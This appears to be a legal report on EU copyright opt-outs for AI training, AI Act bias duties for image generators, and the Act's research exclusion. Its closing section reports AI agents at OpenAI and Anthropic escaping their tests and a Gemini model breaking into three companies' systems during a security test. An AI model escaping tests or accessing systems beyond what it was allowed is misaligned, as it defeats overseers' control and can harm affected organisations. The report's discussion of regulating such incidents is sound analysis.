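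Neither ruling settles how similar an extracted picture must be to the original to show that the model has stored it. Copied lyrics are easy to identify because a reader can compare the words, but a generated portrait may share its pose and lighting with a training photograph and differ in every detail of the face.

### What makes an opt-out valid

A rightholder who opts out must do so "in an appropriate manner", which for works freely available online means in machine-readable form. Recital 18 gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. Much of the uncertainty about what counts as machine-readable comes from the second example, because people write terms and conditions in ordinary sentences.

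Kneschke's case depended partly on this. The Hamburg Regional Court, in remarks that were not needed for its decision, leaned towards accepting a reservation in plain language because modern software can process it. The appeal court was stricter. It found that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph, could reliably read such a clause and act on it.

Mondaq's article reports that the first judges in Hamburg treated the opt-out as a declaration that people can read, while a court in Amsterdam treated it as a signal for machines. Both readings have support in the directive's text.

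Szpunar's position is between them. According to Cornelißen, he accepts robots.txt, including Google-Extended, the entry a site can use to refuse to let Google train on its content. He thinks terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them. If the Court agrees, the same sentence on a website could have been useless in 2021 and valid in 2026. That is awkward, but it follows from the term "machine-readable", whose meaning depends on what machines can read. A developer who crawls today with a good language model would struggle to claim that it could not understand the sentence "No use for AI training".

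A developer might still argue that it never saw the terms. Crawlers often fetch image files directly, without opening the page where the terms appear, and an agency may publish its terms on a different page from its pictures. The directive does not specify how far a developer has to look for such terms.

The directive does not address what happens when a rightholder opts out after a developer has copied the work. Article 4 allows the developer to keep the copy for as long as the mining requires, which suggests that a later opt-out does not make the earlier copying unlawful. A developer that downloads the work again for its next model would have to respect the opt-out.

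Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles freely accessible have implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them. For training, however, saying nothing has much the same practical effect as granting a free licence, because Article 4 then permits the copying regardless of the author's wishes.

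For checking whether developers respected an opt-out, Szpunar points to the AI Act's training-data summaries, which do not list individual works.

### A university that copies 100,000 artworks

Suppose researchers at a public university want to study how visual styles spread and compile a list of 100,000 digital artworks that are still in copyright. (Paintings whose copyright has expired would need no exception, and Article 14 of the directive generally stops museums from claiming new rights in faithful photographs of them.) Two years later, the university licenses the image model trained on the artworks to a games company that has no influence over the university.

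| Where the artworks are | Number | May the university copy them under Article 3? | Could the company copy them under Article 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open websites, no opt-out | 70,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Open websites, opt-out in robots.txt | 20,000 | Yes | No |
| A subscription database whose contract forbids mining | 8,000 | Yes, because the clause is unenforceable | No, because the clause works as an opt-out |
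| A pirate site | 2,000 | No | No |

The researchers must leave out the pirated files but can copy the other 98,000. The company could have copied only 70,000 of these itself, because the owners of the remaining 28,000 works objected to mining. The company will still benefit from those works through the model.

If Szpunar is right that Article 4 covers generative training, Article 3 very probably covers the university's training too, because both articles rely on the same definition of text and data mining. If the critics are right that generative training is not mining, the university has no exception for training on any of the 98,000 works, including the 70,000 whose owners never objected.

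Nothing in Article 3 makes the earlier copying unlawful because of a later commercial use. The Hamburg Regional Court's reasoning about LAION supports this, since commercial use of the dataset by others did not change the purpose for which LAION had made it. Recital 11 also provides for universities working with companies. Charging a licence fee does not harm the university's status, particularly if the university spends the money on research.

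But if the university had signed the licence before it downloaded the first picture, and the company had specified what the model should draw, a court could easily conclude that the purpose was to develop a product. The university would then have to rely on Article 4 and drop the 28,000 works. Its best evidence of a research purpose would be grant applications, research questions and publications from the period.

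Critics call this pattern "data laundering", because a non-profit body collects what a company may not and the company takes the result. The objection is serious, and the directive addresses it only in part. It bars companies that control the research body and get its results first, but it does not bar an unconnected company from buying the results afterwards. Legislators could close the gap by requiring companies to license the opted-out works before they use such a model commercially. A court could hardly read that requirement into Article 3, because the exception there depends on who copied the works and why.

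Suppose the researchers test the model before licensing it and find that simple prompts return 30 of the artworks almost exactly. On the London judge's view, the weights are not copies and the company can use them. The Munich court would treat the weights as containing those 30 works, so sending the file to the company would reproduce them. This would be true whether or not the owners had opted out, because the mining exceptions do not cover memorised works.

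The university would also have a copyright problem if memorising does not count as mining, because neither Article 3 nor Article 4 would then cover a memorised work. The sensible course is to remove duplicates from the data, retrain and test again, because models mostly memorise pictures that appear many times.

If the company asks for the 98,000 pictures to train its next model, the university should refuse. Article 3 lets the university keep its copies for scientific research, but not hand them over for product development. The company has to collect the works itself under Article 4, check for opt-outs on the day it copies them, and leave out works by any artist who has objected since the university made its copies. Whether licensing the model also makes the university a provider with duties under the AI Act is a separate question.

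### What the Court of Justice could settle

The Court heard *Like Company v Google* on 10 March 2026, according to the IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026). The judges began deliberating after Szpunar's opinion. By early December 2026, the Court had not issued a judgment or announced a date for one.

If the Court follows Szpunar, it will declare the two training questions inadmissible and answer only those about Gemini's replies to users. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) had already doubted whether the case was suitable. It called the applicability of EU copyright law to AI training "the billion-euro question" but saw little connection between that question and the facts, which centre on a chatbot's summary of one news article.

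If the Court answers, it can settle whether training reproduces works and whether Article 4 covers it. These are questions of EU law, and the answer would bind national courts that face the same problem, including in cases about pictures. The Court might also address the form of an opt-out and how the three-step test applies. It would not decide who counts as a research organisation, since the Hungarian court asked only about Article 4. National courts have to assess the evidence on whether a particular model has memorised a particular picture.

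The LAION case would suit the questions about image models better if it reached the EU Court of Justice, because it concerns a photograph, an opt-out in plain language and a non-profit body with commercial users. Germany's Federal Court of Justice can refer questions of EU law to that court. The Munich dispute could likewise bring the question of memorised works before the EU court.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of independent academics, warns that a rash decision by the Court could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinationals from outside Europe offer AI as a service and creators still lack a say or a fair share of the revenue. The concern is plausible for images, because a few agencies hold enormous licensed collections that a university could not afford to match.

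Courts can decide whether Article 4 covers training, but only legislators can create a fee for artists whose work developers use under the exception. The directive required the Commission to review it, no sooner than 7 June 2026, and that review is the most obvious route for Parliament's demands.

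## What the Act requires about biased images

The AI Act does not require image generators to produce unbiased pictures. A company that sells a system that draws almost every engineer as a man will usually break no rule in the Act, provided it marks the pictures as AI-generated and meets its other duties. The Act mentions bias several times, but those provisions apply only to particular organisations and require less than their wording suggests.

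| Provision | Whom it concerns | What it does about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Requires them to check their data for certain biases and act on what they find |
| Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | Requires them to describe their methods for detecting bias in the data, where applicable |
| Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include discrimination |
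| Article 4a | Any provider or deployer who wants to use it | Permits the use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias |

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to limit the risk that biased output becomes later input.

### Data for high-risk systems

The strictest rules on bias are in Article 10, which covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, the provider must know where the data came from and what it assumes they represent. It must look for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data and how to fill them.

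The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, including the people on whom the provider intends it to be used. A dataset of Finnish patients may be representative for a tool meant for Finnish hospitals but not for one sold across Europe. This test works poorly for a general image generator, which has no fixed group of people for the data to represent. That may be one reason why nobody could simply extend Article 10 to generators.

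Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. If an employer generates a picture of an all-male team for a job advertisement and uses another AI system to decide who sees the advertisement, the targeting system is high-risk because the Act lists that use under recruitment. The image generator isn't, since it neither selects nor targets anybody. The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

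### Documentation and systemic risks

Providers of general-purpose models must describe their training data in the technical documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of the list of required contents, this description includes "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". The annex doesn't prescribe a method, set a limit on bias or require providers to correct the biases they find. This entry covers the training data, not the generated images.

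The words "where applicable" leave room for a provider to report nothing because it never looked for bias. The AI Office could argue that bias is obviously relevant to a model that generates images of people, but the annex gives it little basis for demanding more than a description.

The public doesn't normally see this documentation, because the GPAI Code only encourages signatories to publish parts of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Transparency Chapter*. The exemption for some open-source models applies here too, unless the model poses systemic risk. Outside researchers can audit open-weight image models most easily, so the models with the most public evidence of bias may have no official documentation about it.

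Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model and assess and mitigate the risks it could cause at EU level. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, over a hundred times the estimate for Stable Diffusion 1. A model made only for images is unlikely to exceed that threshold, but the largest chatbots do, and some of them also generate images.

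Recital 110 of the Act includes harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that deserve attention. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, so much depends on the GPAI Code. The Code's safety chapter includes non-discrimination among many examples that signatories draw on when they list possible risks, and "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of risk. But bias isn't one of the four specified risks that every signatory must address, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

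The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected to this approach while the Code was still a draft, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It criticised the drafters for moving discrimination to a list of optional risks, and attributed the move to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities.

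The final Code keeps the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most capable models. Image bias can hardly meet it, because image models were already drawing stereotypes in 2022. CDT's side can answer that the Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's reach, and that a stereotype does more damage in a product with hundreds of millions of users, whether or not older models had it too. But the Code counts reach only as a contributing factor, so a signatory could probably leave stereotyped pictures off its list of risks without consequence.

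### Sensitive data under Article 4a

Checking whether a dataset underrepresents an ethnic group usually requires knowing who belongs to that group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally forbids processing data on ethnic origin and other "special categories", which include religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation.

The exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced it with a wider one in Article 4a.

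| | Old Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | The same providers, deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other systems and models |
| For which biases | Those that Article 10 requires the provider to look for | The same for high-risk providers. For everyone else, biases likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |
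| Safeguards | Six conditions | The same six conditions |
| Duty to look for bias | Yes, under Article 10(2) | Yes for high-risk providers, still under Article 10(2). Expressly none for the others |

The processing must be strictly necessary, and all six conditions apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
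- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The EU's legislators explain in the preamble to the Omnibus that correcting bias is a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows exceptions. They wanted high-risk providers to be able to prepare early, so Article 4a already applies although the duties in Article 10 do not yet.

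Article 4a's exception for special categories of personal data has limited use for image generators. Sex and gender are not special categories, so a company can count the women in its training photographs under the ordinary rules of the GDPR. A generated image of an engineer who resembles no real person is not personal data, so an audit of the output doesn't normally need the exception either. Article 4a becomes useful when a developer wants to record the ethnic origin of real people in its training pictures, for instance to find out whether the dataset contains enough Black doctors.

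It is less clear that such a developer qualifies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reads the exception for systems that are not high-risk as limited to "narrowly defined high-impact scenarios". The legislators' own example, tools that score applications for public permits, supports this narrow reading. The text is wider, though, because it requires only that a bias be likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination and equality between women and men. A developer who relies on the wider reading will probably have to defend it. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the scope to be clearly limited, and these authorities will supervise much of this processing.

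Because Article 4a bans access by other parties, a laboratory cannot rely on it to publish photographs of real faces with ethnicity labels so that others can check their own models. It is uncertain whether the laboratory may send the photographs to an outside annotation firm that works on its instructions.

### What audits find

Researchers usually audit a generator by giving it neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse", and counting who appears. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues did this for about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion and other models, and the images showed mostly white men.

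In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) asked whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They tested four generations of the model on 20 occupations, with five phrasings of each prompt and 20 images per phrasing, for a total of 8,000 images. They then used DeepFace software to classify the apparent gender of the person in each image and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2023.

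| Version | Men in all images | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 29.1 points |

SD 3 Medium looks clearly the best in the first two columns, but in the third it is slightly worse than SD 1.5, the oldest version. Different columns could therefore be used to argue that the models have become fairer or that they haven't.

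The models exaggerated some existing differences and reversed others. In the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women are 82% of US social workers but only 22% of the social workers in SD 2.1's pictures. The software classified about 59% of all the people as white, a share that rose slightly from the oldest model version to the newest.

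The measurements are less precise than the reported decimals suggest. One researcher checked only 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The researchers ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a gender even when it finds no face, so a welder behind a mask still gets a label. They generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height SDXL is built for, which may have affected its poor result. None of this is likely to explain a gap of 60 points for social workers, but it could matter for the small differences between versions.

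Results for other products are mixed. Gupta and Brown made 100 images of five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and found 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same occupations. Their GPT-image-1 sample was very small and came from a single prompt. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested Midjourney v6.1, DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev and two others and found systematic gender and ethnicity bias. People also rated the images, and the standard bias metrics only partly matched their ratings, so a generator can score well on a metric and still seem biased to people.

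Asking for diversity in the prompt doesn't reliably produce it. In a pilot with five models and five occupations, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts written to encourage diversity. Some models produced a more varied set of people, some hardly changed, and some overcorrected, so that everybody looked alike again.

All these audits used still images, so they provide little evidence about video generators. None tested the image models that lead the market in late 2026, such as FLUX 3 or GPT Images 2.0.

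### How many engineers should be women?

Each version of Stable Diffusion drew 100 engineers, of whom 96 or 97 were men. A version that drew 4 women is a convenient example for the usual metric.

Gupta and Brown subtract the share of women in the workforce from the share in the pictures. Women are 16% of US engineers in their data:

4% − 16% = −12 percentage points

Women appear in 4% of the model's 100 images, a quarter of their 16% share of the US profession. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%, which is still below 16%. The 4% is also 46 percentage points below an even split between men and women.

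Whether the model is 12 or 46 points biased depends on what the picture is for. A textbook publisher who wants to show pupils what engineering looks like today could defend 16% women. Someone who wants girls to see themselves as engineers could defend 50%, and would say that a model which matches the workforce only reproduces the history of who could enter the profession. A European authority would have a further problem, because the share of women differs between countries and US statistics are hardly the right benchmark for pictures in Poland or Portugal.

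Job titles add to the trouble. Between 1% and 18% of the "scientists" in the audit were women, and the shortfall changes enormously with the kind of scientist one has in mind:

| Baseline | Share of women | Shortfall in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| US physicists | about 20% | 2 to 19 points |
| All US life, physical and social scientists | 48% | 30 to 47 points |
| Even split | 50% | 32 to 49 points |
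| US psychologists | about 75% | 57 to 74 points |

Two baselines can even give different directions of change, as with images of pilots. The three older versions drew 80% to 88% of pilots as men, and SD 3 Medium drew 98%. Gupta and Brown call this a notable regression, which it is when measured against an even split. But only 9% of US pilots are women, so the older versions showed more women than the profession has, and SD 3 Medium showed fewer.

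The three older versions drew 71% to 80% of social workers as men, so they fail whether the baseline is an even split or the actual workforce. SD 3 Medium drew 45% as men, which is close to an even split but leaves women 27 points short of their share of the workforce. A legal limit on bias would have to specify which baseline applies.

### Does the Act leave a gap?

An image can harm a group by demeaning it or leaving it out, even if nobody loses a job, loan or university place because of it. Researchers call this representational harm, and one view is that the Act fails to deal with it.

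There is a fairly strong case that the Act, as it stands, requires little about biased images. Article 10 doesn't reach ordinary generators, the documentation for general-purpose models is confidential, and the Code largely lets signatories decide whether bias counts as a systemic risk. Other EU laws don't fill the gap. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising, and the GDPR protects real people, not a fictional engineer in a generated image.

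The opposing view is that bias law should apply where somebody is treated worse, and that it already does. Discrimination law covers the employer who rejects women, the high-risk rules cover the software that ranks their applications, and the GDPR covers the use of their data. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer had discriminated by publicly saying it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A generated picture of an all-male team is far weaker evidence of discrimination than such a statement, but a court could consider it alongside other facts.

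Supporters of this second view add that a general duty would be unworkable. Somebody would have to decide which occupations and groups to count, in which country and against which baseline, and those decisions would amount to an official opinion on what society should look like. A provider's own choice can also go badly. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of pictures of people after the system, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, drew Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms.

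The objection is convincing against a duty to produce balanced pictures but much weaker against a duty to measure how balanced they are. A provider could run a fixed list of prompts, publish how many women and men appear, and let readers choose their own baseline. This would still involve choices, since Raza and colleagues, for example, sorted people into only two genders and three races. But measuring would be a much smaller imposition than an official quota, and the providers of large models already have the staff to do it.

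The claim that existing law is enough holds for decisions about people but not for pictures, because neither the high-risk rules nor the GDPR was designed to cover images of fictional people, such as an engineer. A more candid defence would be that legislators have decided not to regulate stereotyped pictures, as they did with advertising in 2004.

Even if the Act did contain a duty, complainants would struggle to use it. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from the European network of equality bodies, discusses unclear thresholds, the difficulty of using statistics in court, missing data and the poor fit between technical fairness measures and legal concepts. These problems already affect systems that make decisions about people. Pictures raise a further problem, because the audits count who appears but don't measure whether the pictures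 change what viewers believe or whom they hire. Legislators would want evidence of such effects before imposing a general duty, and supporters of one would do well to collect it.

### Synthetic patients in a diagnostic tool

The Act's bias rules can apply to a laboratory that generates images if those images are used to develop a high-risk system. Suppose a university dermatology group wants to train software to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. It has 10,000 photographs of moles, only 500 of them on dark skin. The group trains an image generator on these photographs, produces 40,000 synthetic images and trains the diagnostic model on all 50,000. Two years later, a spin-off company sells the tool to hospitals.

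Diagnostic software of this kind is a medical device that normally needs an outside assessment, so it is a high-risk system under the Act. The company is the provider, and Article 10 applies to its data, whether the images are photographed or generated.

If the generator reproduces the mix it learned from, 2,000 of the new pictures will show dark skin, bringing the total to 2,500 out of 50,000, still 5%. The group could instead ask for 24,500 pictures of dark skin and 15,500 of light skin, so that the final dataset has 25,000 of each. Everything the generator learned about moles on dark skin would still come from the same 500 photographs, even though the dataset would look representative. The generator may well draw light-skin melanomas and darken the skin around them. Melanoma can look different on dark skin, so the software would then learn the wrong signs from a balanced dataset.

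Article 10 requires the company to examine what its data are supposed to represent, so counting pictures is not enough. It has to test the tool on real patients, since a test on synthetic pictures would show only that the software recognises generated images. Suppose the test set has 200 real melanomas, 10 of them on dark skin, and the tool finds 171 of the 190 on light skin (90%) and 7 of the 10 on dark skin (70%). With only ten cases, the true detection rate on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The company would have to treat this as a gap in its data and find more real photographs of melanomas on dark skin.

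The company may use Article 4a for this check. The photographs are health data, and notes on the patients' ethnic origin would also be sensitive. The first condition, that synthetic data would not be enough, is easy to meet because the company wants to know whether the synthetic data are wrong. The condition on access is harder to meet. If the hospital holds the photographs and the company needs the results, the simplest solution is for the hospital to run the test and share only the totals.

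While the work is still research, the laboratory may fall outside the Act, depending on how one reads the research exclusion. Article 10 will still affect the laboratory, because the company must account for the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. If the laboratory didn't record which photographs trained the generator or how many patients they came from, the company may have to rebuild the dataset. A university that markets the tool under its own name is the provider and has all these duties itself.

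The company has until August 2028, when the Act's rules for medical devices start to apply, to make its data comply. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit individual requirements, including those in Article 10, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Medical device law requires clinical evidence but no comparable examination of training data for bias, so the company shouldn't count on an exemption from the Act's duty to examine it.

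## Three views of the exclusion for scientific research

A university that builds an image generator, makes deep fakes or trains a general-purpose model could have any of the duties described so far, unless its work falls under one of two exclusions in Article 2, which sets the scope of the AI Act. Lawyers disagree about how much these exclusions cover. Some think they take research out of the Act altogether. Others think they are so narrow that ordinary academic work often falls under the Act. Still others fear that companies will use them to pass off product development as research.

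### What Article 2 excludes

Article 2(6) takes a system or model out of the Act if its developers built it specifically for scientific research and development and that is the "sole purpose" for which they put it into service. The exclusion extends to whatever the system or model produces, since the Act adds the words "including their output". Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development work on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

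If psychologists train a generator of realistic faces to study how well people recognise generated portraits, Article 2(8) excludes the training from the Act. Once they use the generator to produce portraits for the study, they have probably put it into service for their own use, and only Article 2(6) can then keep it outside the Act. That exclusion lasts as long as research is the generator's only purpose. If the university's press office starts making posters with it, the posters need a machine-readable mark.

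The legislators explain in recital 25 that they wanted the Act to respect the freedom of science and not to undermine research and development. They also exempted "product-oriented" research until release, so a company can develop a commercial generator before the Act applies to it. But any other AI system that researchers use remains subject to the Act, and all research must follow recognised ethical standards and the rest of EU law, including copyright and data protection law.

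In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission applies the exclusions to the Act's bans too. Developers may, for example, experiment before release with techniques that would be illegally manipulative in a consumer product. By the same reasoning, the December 2026 ban on systems that make intimate images without consent would not in itself stop a laboratory from studying how to detect such images, although criminal and data protection law would still apply.

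### The case for leaving research out entirely

One argument for reading the exclusion broadly is that it covers research systems "including their output". Those words would be pointless if the psychologists still had to mark or label their portraits. A second argument is that Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of scientific research, and where a law allows more than one reading, courts should prefer the one that respects fundamental rights.

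The European Commission largely supports this reading in its guidelines on Article 50. It applies the exclusion to the output of generative systems, including deep fakes, that people use in the context of scientific research. In its example, researchers build an AI system that talks and test whether people can tell it from a human speaker. For the study, the researchers don't have to tell people that they are talking to a machine or mark the generated speech, as they normally would.

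The exemption from the notice is essential because participants who read the notice would already know the answer. Studies of deep fakes have the same need. Clark and Lewandowsky could measure the effect of a warning only because some of their participants saw the fake confession without one.

The Commission's example is broader than Article 2(6), which mentions only putting a system into service. In the example, the researchers may "place on the market or put into service" their talking system. The Commission apparently treats the research purpose as decisive even when people outside the laboratory can get the system.

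The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero also concludes that the Act is "largely not applicable to research activities". *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) quotes him as an opponent and gives two more arguments for his side. One is that placing something on the market requires commercial activity, which academics who publish their work are not engaged in. The other is that the Act is at least partly product safety law, and products come from industry. Supporters could add that research has its own safeguards against deception, such as ethics committees, consent forms and debriefing after the experiment.

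This case is strong for a system that researchers built for one study and use only in that study, but weaker beyond that. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission says that the duties apply as soon as the system or its output serves any other purpose. A court can use the Charter to choose between two readings, but it can hardly use it to ignore the word "sole".

### How ordinary academic work can fall under the Act

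Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that the Act applies to far more research than AI researchers realise. Researchers typically download a model, adapt it, write a paper and upload their code and weights to a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Many also put a demonstration online. The demonstration is an AI system, and offering it for download or online use can count as placing it on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(6) covers only putting into service, so it protects systems that researchers use in-house or hand directly to a collaborator but may not cover a public release.

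A project can fail the "sole purpose" condition much earlier. If a camera maker pays for part of the face study and its engineers intend to reuse the generator, research is no longer the only purpose, even though the psychologists' daily work has not changed. Wernick and Meding point out that researchers can rarely foresee when a project with a company will stop meeting the condition.

They also question whether uploading a model is research at all. They use a dictionary definition of research as systematic inquiry that aims to add to knowledge, and suggest that researchers can complete such an inquiry without uploading anything. This is their weakest argument, because other scientists often can't check a machine learning result without the code and the weights. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages authors to publish both. It's more natural to treat publication as part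 of the inquiry.

The argument from the wording of Article 2(6) is much stronger. The Act often names placing on the market and putting into service together, so the legislators probably had a reason for leaving out placing on the market here. The Commission's example of the talking system now supports the opposite reading, but a court could dismiss it as loose drafting.

Wernick and Meding's reply to the point about commercial activity is less convincing. They rely on the Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Under the guide, a non-profit body can act commercially, depending on how regularly it supplies goods and what it intends, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists usually doesn't count. This shows that a university can act commercially, for instance when it licenses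 a model to a games company, but not that a doctoral student does so by uploading weights once. They also infer a broad meaning of "commercial" from the Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use, but that exemption concerns people who use AI systems and has little bearing on people who supply them.

Their claim that the exclusions don't protect research on prohibited systems is also doubtful. Article 2(6) excludes research systems from the whole regulation, including its bans, and the Commission accepts this.

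Wernick and Meding cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not Article 50. Most of their reasoning about demonstrations, partners and the sole purpose also applies to image generators, but the burden is lighter. Adding a watermark and signed metadata takes a laboratory far less work than running a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk product.

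Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), of the Bruno Kessler Foundation, an Italian research institute, share the worry in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*. They call the exclusions conceptually incoherent and argue that the legislators relied on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research, although much AI research mixes the two. This criticism fits the copyright exceptions better than Article 2(6), which depends on what a system is for and doesn't mention who pays.

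They do raise a harder problem, which is whether the developer of a research model that later enters ordinary use must check compliance all the way back to the model's origin. They consider that practically impossible, and it is at least very difficult for a laboratory that never recorded where its training pictures came from. They also recall that the GDPR's special rules for research were meant to give flexibility but often became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions.

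Wernick and Meding would like the legislators to revise the Act, or an authoritative interpretation confirming that researchers are free to publish. They also want public research institutions to get the same support and consideration as small firms. To protect consumers, they suggest that published research systems could carry a notice such as "pre-compliant research publication", with safeguards against companies that publish to escape their duties.

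Until that happens, they advise researchers to take these precautions:

- Publish only the model, without an interface, where possible.
- State that the model is for scientific research only and not for high-risk uses.
- Allow access only for research.
- Make everyone who downloads it accept that any other use significantly changes its intended purpose and may make them responsible as a provider.

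The first precaution is the most useful for image generators because the marking duty applies to systems, not models. The others are less certain. Wernick and Meding concede that nobody knows how far such terms limit a provider's liability. They also concede that the advice fits general-purpose models badly and won't protect a model with obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### How companies could misuse the exclusion

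The legal scholar Liane Colonna asked in the title of a 2023 article whether the Act's research exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning a way to arrange an activity so that it falls under the lightest available rules. Wernick and Meding cite her work on how research now takes place in networks of universities and companies. Like her, they accept that reading the exemption too generously would weaken companies' duties.

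An image company might be tempted to call an unreleased generator a research prototype, let several hundred employees and contractors make pictures with it, and use their feedback to improve the product. If the exclusion covered this, none of the pictures would need a mark, even those that ended up in public, and the company would avoid costs that competitors bore by marking their output from the start. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, lists other hypothetical tricks, including deployment offshore, simulations that use live data, and models split across several systems.

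Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the existing text already rules out much of this. He wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, and is mainly concerned with companies that use their own unreleased models to build the next ones. His argument runs as follows:

1. A company that lets its staff in the EU work with an unreleased system has put it into service, because own use counts.
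2. Article 2(8) covers only work that comes before any deployment, inside or outside the company, so it no longer helps.
3. Article 2(6) remains, but it requires that the company both developed the system for scientific research and uses it for nothing else.
4. The legislators mention product-oriented research separately in recital 25, and leave it free only until release or first use. Scientific research must therefore be something different.
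5. A system that a company uses to improve its products has a product-oriented purpose, so the Act applies to it.

The argument depends on the meaning of "scientific research", which the Act does not define. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which also separates scientific research from research for products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research for products includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. From this he derives two criteria, scale and purpose.

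Under these criteria, scientific research would include training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it. It would also include mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs. Finding a way to use graphics processors more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The criterion of scale, taken from chemistry, doesn't suit AI well, as Pistillo partly admits. A tonne limit makes sense for a toxic substance, but pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. The criterion of purpose is more useful, though scientific and commercial purposes can be hard to separate, because a company may turn a general finding about how networks learn into its next product. The objection to his reading is that it would also deny the exclusion to academics. A university system that helps researchers improve a commercial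 partner's generator fails his test just as a company's own system does.

### Companies' own tests

Pistillo's question became urgent after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a security test. None of these incidents involved images, but the answer to Pistillo's question also affects when a company developing image models must start to comply.

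Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, responded to such arguments in MLex (2026), saying that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world.

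The Commission has given several answers on whether the Act covers internal use and testing. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, objected that this gave too little legal certainty. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews in October, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. But the Commission told Soares that the duties for the most powerful models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement.

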